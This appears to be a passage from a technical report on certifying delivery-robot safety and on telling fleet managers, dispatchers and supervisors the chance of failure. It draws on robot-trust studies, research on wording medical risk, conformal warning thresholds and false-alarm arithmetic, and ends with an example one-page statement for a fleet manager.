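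| Approval system | Standard of comparison | Required ε | Required δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | none for automated driving as a whole | none | none |
| European Union | manually driven vehicles in comparable services | none; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is indicative | none, but manufacturers must describe the uncertainty |
| UNECE | competent and careful human driver | apparently none | apparently none |
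| United Kingdom, 2024 Act | careful and competent human drivers | none | none |

### Research certificates in approval practice

Approval systems don't require the conformal margins, barrier certificates or PAC bounds found in the research literature, and Waymo doesn't mention them in its account of its safety process. The main overlap with the research is the simplest tool, a Clopper–Pearson method. Waymo uses it to calculate confidence intervals for its crash reductions, but does so after release and for a whole fleet.

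A manufacturer could still submit a certificate as part of its evidence. The EU application form has separate entries for acceptance criteria, results and the uncertainty of the results, so the manufacturer could report both ε and δ. The proposed UN guidance would let manufacturers combine several approaches. In either case, the certificate would count as evidence only if the assessor accepted its assumptions, and no rule sets a maximum for δ.

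A bigger obstacle is that published bounds on the probability of failure are too high. A bound of 1% per 15-minute trip amounts to about 4% per hour, which is 400,000 times the EU's indicative figure, although the bound covers failures of any kind and the EU figure covers only deaths. A certificate this loose cannot support the main claim of a road vehicle's safety case. It could support a narrower claim, such as how often pedestrians leave the region predicted for them, but other evidence would have to show that the vehicle usually avoids a collision when they do.

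## Telling operators the probability of failure

The people who run a robot fleet make different decisions, so they need the risk of failure presented in different forms. Experiments with robots suggest that people respond fairly sensibly to success rates and to a robot's reports of its own chance of success. But the robots in those experiments failed far more often than any safety certificate would allow. Most of the evidence on how to explain a risk of 1 in 1,000 comes from medicine.

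### Three messages

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes assessments that a robot makes before, during and after a task. Before a trip, the delivery company needs two separate messages: the certificate, which covers all trips, and an estimate for that trip.

| Message | Who needs it | Decision | Example |
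|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Fleet manager | Whether to run the service, where, and with how many staff | At most 1 trip in 1,000 ends in contact with a person |
| Estimate for one trip | Dispatcher or user | Whether to send the robot, change its route or watch it closely | This route passes a street market, so the risk is about five times the average |
| Warning | Remote supervisor or safety driver | Whether to stop the robot or take over now | Robot 17 may come too close to someone in the next three seconds |

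The certificate limits an average risk, so the dispatcher can't use it to judge whether the trip past the market is riskier than usual. The dispatcher can use the estimate for that, but it usually comes with no guarantee. A robot might estimate the risk at 1 in 5,000 before every trip when the true figure is 1 in 500. The company can discover this only by comparing many estimates with what happened on those trips.

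### Success rates and descriptions of failures

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people who aren't roboticists use the results of robot tests. In the study, 101 people recruited online judged 16 household tasks, such as closing an oven door, that robot arms had attempted in published research. Another 11 recruits were excluded because they didn't finish or repeatedly failed checks that they had read the information.

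Before each task, participants saw some combination of four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate
- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- the measured success rate on a similar task
- a failure that had occurred on the similar task

Each participant saw all 16 combinations, including one with no information. They rated statements such as "I trust the robot to do the task on its own" on a five-point scale. Then they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The probability that the video showed a success was equal to the robot's real success rate.

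Participants trusted robots with higher success rates more and were more comfortable having them at home. The success rate explained about 26% of the variation in each rating (R² = 0.26), while the amount of information explained only about 1%. Receiving more information correlated modestly with feeling better informed (r = 0.265).

Descriptions of failures did not make participants more comfortable, but 63% found the robot's estimate of how it would fail useful, and 71% found descriptions of real failures on a similar task useful. The corresponding figures for success rates were 79% and 84%. A description can help without reassuring anyone, because a person who knows that the robot may drop a vase can be ready to catch it.

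Only the robot's estimated success rate made people better at predicting the outcome, and they were still right just 61.9% of the time. The estimates were actually the measured rates, and anyone who predicted success whenever the rate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sheidlower and colleagues didn't ask participants for a prediction. They inferred one from how confident participants were that the robot would succeed, and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

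People may also be too easily satisfied with a robot's success rate. When participants were most confident in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, a failure almost one time in four. If that is enough for confidence, 99.9% would reassure almost anyone, but at that rate the delivery fleet would still have 30 contacts with people a month. A safety statement should therefore give the number of failures.

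In their written answers, 31 participants preferred numbers from real test data, 30 preferred the robot's estimates, and many used both. Nineteen said that real data helped only if the tested task was similar enough to the new one. The delivery company can provide both the contact rate from its test trips and an estimate for each new route, as long as it labels them clearly.

In a second study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. Most found all four kinds of information useful. There were no significant differences between the kinds, but a study this small could detect only large ones. Seeing the robot in person seems to have made people think more about damage. One participant worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor.

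The success rates in the online study came from only 5 to 12 trials per task, and participants saw no margin of error. A robot that wiped a cutting board in 5 out of 5 trials was listed with a success rate of 100%, although the 95% lower confidence limit is 55%. The study therefore doesn't show how people deal with uncertainty about a success rate.

### Reports from the robot before a task

Other researchers have tested robots that describe their chances of success in words. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abort the mission. On some missions they saw a rating such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". (This "confidence" is a prediction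 about one mission, unrelated to a certificate's confidence level.) The rating was based on 100 simulations of the mission and ranged from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received random ratings instead, and everyone also did missions without a rating.

Fewer missions ended in a crater when participants had an accurate report than when they had none. Conlon and colleagues give the effect size (Cramér's V) as 0.22 and call it moderate, but their test statistic of 19.8 for 904 missions gives 0.15, which is a small effect. The test also treats the missions as independent, although each participant did several.

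Part of the improvement probably came from participants aborting more missions when they had a report. This was often the right choice. A mission was worth 5 bonus points, and participants lost all 5 if it failed but only 3 if they aborted. Ignoring a small penalty for driving manually, aborting gave a higher expected score whenever the chance of success was below 40%.

Accurate reports did not significantly raise questionnaire ratings of trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). Better driving by the robot raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. But *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), by the same team, reports increased trust. For safety, it matters more whether people take over at the right moments. People drove more themselves when an accurate report was unfavorable, but they also tended to follow the random reports. Inaccurate reports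 can therefore make a supervisor's decisions worse, so the company should check trip estimates against outcomes before showing them to dispatchers.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises several experiments with the same kind of report. In one, people supervised a simulated doughnut-delivery robot. Those who received the robot's assessments of the likely outcome and of its planning method completed more deliveries on average than other groups.

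### Updating the report during a trip

A report made before the trip is out of date once the robot meets an unexpected obstacle. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), a robot checks its position every second against its prediction. It adds up the probabilities of all positions that were less likely than the one it observes. If the total falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the trip ten times and issues a new report.

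The comparison took about 3 milliseconds and the new simulations took 46 seconds on average. A method this slow can help when the pavement is blocked but not when a child steps out. Ten simulations also give only a rough estimate.

The researchers tried the method in ten demonstrations by putting a cardboard box in a real robot's way. The robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor steered it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations don't show how well other people would use the reports. The paper suggests a less sensitive trigger for a food delivery robot than for a Mars rover, to avoid needless delays.

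### Numbers, words and very small risks

A label such as "very bad" may be enough for a supervisor who only has to choose between watching and taking over. A fleet manager needs numbers to plan staffing, because people interpret words for probabilities very differently.

Some of the clearest evidence that people overestimate risks described in words comes from leaflets about the side effects of medicines. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients who took statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%. If a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day, a manager who took "contact with pedestrians is rare" to mean 18% of trips would expect 180 contacts a day instead of one.

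Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, studied decisions under uncertainty in general. They advise managers to use numbers. Their results suggest that stating a probability in words can distort decisions even when readers translate the words into the right number.

Readers can also misjudge numerical probabilities. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, on explaining the risk of broken bones, lists two common errors: people focus on the number of cases and neglect the total, and they see "10 out of 100" as different from "1 out of 10". The company should therefore give every rate out of the same total. If it gives one version's contact rate as 1 in 1,000 and another's as 3 in 10,000, some readers will think the second is worse, even though it is lower.

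Two experiments with medical information suggest that frequencies such as "1 in 1,000" work better than percentages for some readers. Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* that very small probabilities are hard to interpret in any format. One remedy is to convert them into the number of events over a period that the reader plans for, such as the fleet's 30 contacts a month. Writers often omit the period. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found that only 68 of 198 patient decision aids gave one.

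Pictures can also convey probability. In an experiment by Schömbs and colleagues, 36 people worked with a robot arm that sorted possibly defective boxes of pills. The robot showed its confidence either with a group of icons on a screen or by hesitating. The type of display affected how people reached their decisions and how transparent they found the robot. Icons are less practical for small risks, since a picture of 1 in 1,000 needs a thousand icons. A commentary on a review of health communication concludes in its title that there is *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

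*Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that hesitation doesn't require anyone to watch a screen or understand statistics. But hesitation may reflect caution, giving way, replanning or failure, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026). A pedestrian who sees a delivery robot slow down can't tell whether it is letting them pass or has lost track of them.

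| Advice | Where the evidence comes from | Tested with robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe likely failures; give both test data and estimates | Household robots | Yes, with members of the public |
| Report the robot's chances before a task | Mostly simulated robots | Yes |
| Use numbers instead of words | Medicine, general decision-making | No test found |
| Use frequencies instead of percentages | Medicine | No test found |
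| State the period | Reviews of medical leaflets; common sense | No test found |

### Explaining a bound together with its confidence level

A search of preprints from 2023 onwards found no study of whether operators understand a statement with both a failure bound and a confidence level. The closest work, by Sheidlower and colleagues, used success rates without a confidence level.

Operators seem likely to misunderstand the stated probability, since even trained people often misread confidence intervals. An operator who reads "at most 0.1% of trips, with 95% confidence" might think that 5% of trips are dangerous. It is also hard to predict how the information will affect operators' decisions. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings, found that different ways of presenting the uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly.

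Having two numbers also makes it easy to present the same evidence in a better or worse light. A test of 2,995 trips without a contact supports all of these statements:

| Confidence level | Bound per trip | Contacts a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.077% | 23 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 30 |
| 99% | 0.154% | 46 |

A manager might choose a supplier that promises at most 23 contacts over one that promises at most 46, even though their robots did equally well and only the confidence levels differ. The buyer can prevent this by setting one confidence level for all suppliers. The manager then has to compare only the maximum number of contacts, and a plain sentence can explain the confidence level.

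### Warnings with a limited miss rate

A warning during a trip has to come before the robot hits someone. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how to limit the share of dangerous situations in which no warning sounds. The method calibrates a warning threshold in the same way as the margin around pedestrians, but uses only recordings of dangerous situations. For the delivery robot, these could be situations in which it will come within 30 centimetres of a person unless someone intervenes. Each recording's score is how close to the person the robot's software predicted it would come.

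With 39 recordings and an acceptable miss rate α of 5%, the threshold is the second-largest predicted distance. If that is 1.6 metres, the robot warns whenever it predicts that it will pass within 1.6 metres of someone. The 5% limit on misses holds even if the predictions are bad, as long as new dangerous situations are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

Luo and colleagues find that about 30 recordings are enough in practice for a 5% miss rate without too many false alarms. If 1 trip in 1,000 is dangerous, the fleet needs about a month to record 30.

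The 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings. Luo and colleagues say that a guarantee with a confidence level needs far more data, in proportion to 1/ε². For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, their formula requires about 600 dangerous situations, but it relies on a general inequality that is very cautious for low rates. The exact binomial formula requires only 59 if the robot uses the largest predicted distance as its threshold.

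They tested the method on recordings of real driving, using an existing program to predict the paths of other vehicles. With roughly 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the limit. On one of the two data sets, the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases. The method worked less well for a robot that grasps objects. It gave false alarms in 11% of successful grasps when the limit on missed failures was 5%, and in 4% when the limit was 10%. When they replaced the predictions with random numbers, the miss rate was still within the limit, but the system gave false alarms at least 90% of the time.

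Luo and colleagues say the guarantee is more useful to a single driver than to a fleet. Most drivers will have at most one collision, so it matters little to them whether misses cluster, but a company could see several misses on the same foggy morning. They found little sign of clustering in the driving data. At a 6% limit, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 across 100 random splits of the data. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, roughly what independent misses would produce among 50 dangerous cases. But random splits mix good and bad days, so they can't show whether misses cluster on bad days.

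### When most warnings are false

Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 is dangerous, and the warning system misses 5% of dangerous trips and sounds on 2% of safe ones. Over 100,000 trips, or 100 days, the fleet would have these results:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous trips | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe trips | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 warnings, 95 are correct, or about 4.5%. The supervisor gets 21 warnings a day, and about one of them is correct. For half of the warnings to be correct, the system would have to give warnings on no more than about 0.1% of safe trips.

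The unit also matters for false alarms. The recordings in one of the driving data sets were 20 seconds long, and a 15-minute trip contains 45 such periods. If a system gives a false alarm in 1% of these periods, independently, it gives at least one on about 36% of trips.

Even experts find this arithmetic difficult. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that doctors often miscalculate how likely a positive test result is to be right, but do much better when they see the same information as frequencies. The table of trips uses frequencies, but no one has tested whether they also help robot supervisors.

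How supervisors would respond to 21 warnings a day is a matter of reasoning here, not of cited evidence. Someone who has seen 20 false alarms in a row is likely to react more slowly to the next warning, or ignore it. The certified miss rate covers only the warning system. If the supervisor acts on 80% of warnings, regardless of whether they are real, then

1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%

of dangerous trips get no response, almost five times the certified rate. A system that misses 10% of dangers but gives far fewer false alarms could be safer. If the supervisor acts on 95% of its warnings, only 14.5% of dangerous trips get no response. The company should therefore choose α by testing the system and its supervisors together.

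A robot can also respond to a warning by itself. If every robot slows down for ten seconds at each warning, the fleet loses about three and a half minutes a day in total. A false alarm then does little harm, as long as the robot doesn't brake so sharply that a cyclist runs into it from behind.

A second check can be used to decide when to call a person. Before any warning, the odds that a trip is dangerous are 1 to 999. A warning is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 times as likely on a dangerous trip as on a safe one, which raises the odds to about 1 to 21. If a second system with the same error rates also gives a warning, the odds rise to about 2.3 to 1, or 69%. However, requiring both warnings would miss almost 10% of dangerous trips. These figures assume that the two systems' errors are independent, which is doubtful if both use the same camera.

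Odds are convenient for this kind of calculation. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomised trial in medical education in which frequencies helped people interpret a single test, while odds were clearer for several tests in a row.

Once the system is in use, its error rates become hard to measure. If the supervisor stops the robot after a warning and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the warning was right. The company can replay such cases in simulation to estimate what would have happened without the stop, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator.

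### A statement for the fleet manager

The company can put the certificate on one page for the fleet manager. This example uses the contact limit from the fleet's safety claim. The test result, staffing and list of failures are invented.

| Delivery robots | Hardware revision C, software version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| What counts as a contact | A robot touches a person, or a pram, wheelchair or bicycle with someone in or on it. It counts whoever is at fault. |
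| Contacts to plan for | At most 1 in 1,000 trips on average. With 1,000 trips a day, that is up to 30 contacts a month. At exactly this rate, most months would have between 20 and 41. |
| How sure the company is | The robots made 2,995 test trips without a contact. If their true contact rate were above the limit, they would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of doing this. Version 4.2 was the first version to take the test. |
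| What the test doesn't show | How many contacts will injure someone. |
| Conditions | Trips from the depot to the six central districts, leaving between 7 am and 10 pm, with no snow or ice at departure. |
| Staff | At least one trained remote supervisor for every 20 robots on the street, as in the test. |
| Likely ways of failing | In simulation: a child runs out from behind a parked van, or low sun blinds the camera. On the street, with earlier versions: someone steps in front of the robot because they expect it to stop, or the robot brakes too late on wet leaves. |
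| Worst case considered | A robot knocks someone over at a road crossing. |
| Stop all robots if | The software or hardware changes, a robot fails to record a contact, or there are 15 or more contacts in a week. |
| Stop some robots if | It snows or a trip would leave the six districts (stop those trips), or a robot fails its daily brake or camera check (stop that robot). |

The rows on conditions and staff follow Pagliarani and colleagues, who recommend stating the users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact and any assumptions about training in a safety claim. The staffing row is easy to forget, but if supervisors prevented some contacts during the test, the result no longer applies when the company halves the number of supervisors.

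Sheidlower and colleagues recommend reporting both common and worst-case failures. In related work on AI systems that help people make decisions, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025, *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*) found that people were better at knowing when to rely on their own judgement if they received guidance on the system's capabilities along with its uncertainty.

The manager should treat 30 contacts a month as a limit and expect fewer. A month with 25 contacts is within the limit, but robots that make contact at that rate would have had only about an 8% chance of finishing the test without a contact. After such a month, the manager should check whether anything has changed since the test, even though no rule requires the fleet to stop.

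Since nobody seems to have tested statements like this, the company should try this one on a few managers first. It could ask them how many contacts they expect next month, what the "1 in 20" refers to, and what they would do if it started snowing at noon. If several say that 1 trip in 20 is dangerous, the company needs to rewrite that row.
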